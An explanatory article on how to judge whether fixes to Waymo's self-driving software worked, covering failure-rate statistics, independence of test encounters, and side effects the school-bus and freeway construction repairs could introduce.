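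A repair can fail this test even if it helped. If it halved the failure rate to one in 1,000 encounters, the chance of 1,500 encounters without a failure would be only about 22%. One new failure therefore shows only that the defect isn't completely gone.

The calculation also assumes that the company knew the old rate exactly. In practice, it would have estimated the rate from a few failures. Suppose there were x failures in n₀ encounters before the repair, and none in n₁ encounters after it. If the repair had no effect, the chance that all the failures would fall in the earlier period is

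(n₀ / (n₀ + n₁))ˣ

The table shows how many clean encounters bring this chance down to 5%. The observed rate before the repair is one in 500 in every row.

| Failures before the repair | Encounters before the repair | Clean encounters needed after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 9,500 |
| 3 | 1,500 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 5,000 | about 1,750 |

A single failure is weak evidence of how common the fault was. If it was a rare event that happened to come early, several thousand later encounters without a failure would be unsurprising even if the fault had not been repaired.

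The encounters also need to be reasonably independent. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day in May. If those events happened at one or two work sites, engineers can learn about only one or two layouts of cones from them. Similarly, 1,500 cars passing the same well-marked closure without trouble don't count as 1,500 independent tests. Simulated variations can help engineers find gaps in a repair, but 1,500 versions of one recorded bus stop can't establish a failure rate for all the other stops.

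### Could the repair cause a new fault?

Waymo's school-bus repair makes its cars more likely to wait, so testers should look for cases in which waiting is wrong. The bus may have broken down with its lights on. An ambulance may need to get through from behind, and the repair weakens the rule against blocking priority vehicles. A police officer might also wave the car past the bus, and the car then has to decide whether the officer's signal overrides the bus's.

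The June freeway repair carries a different risk. It makes the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone, so cones stored on the shoulder could cause needless braking. If the car slows from 65 to 45 mph and a driver 40 metres behind doesn't react, the gap closes in about 4.5 seconds. The repair also lowers the priority of other hazards relative to roadworks, so testers should put a stopped lorry in the open lane beside a closed one and check that the car brakes in time instead of hitting the lorry or swerving towards the workers.

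For either repair, developers can run the old and new software on the same recordings and have people review every scene where the outputs differ. Most differences should be intended, but the review would also include unintended ones, such as a car now stopping for an ordinary city bus with its hazard lights on.

Another way to check a repair is to release it gradually, so that repaired and unrepaired cars drive the same streets at the same time. Waymo's school-bus update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in about 50 days, even an unrepaired fleet would have received only about three in that time, too few to compare the two groups. It would work better to count a more frequent warning sign, such as a stopped car starting to creep forward before the bus turns off its lights.
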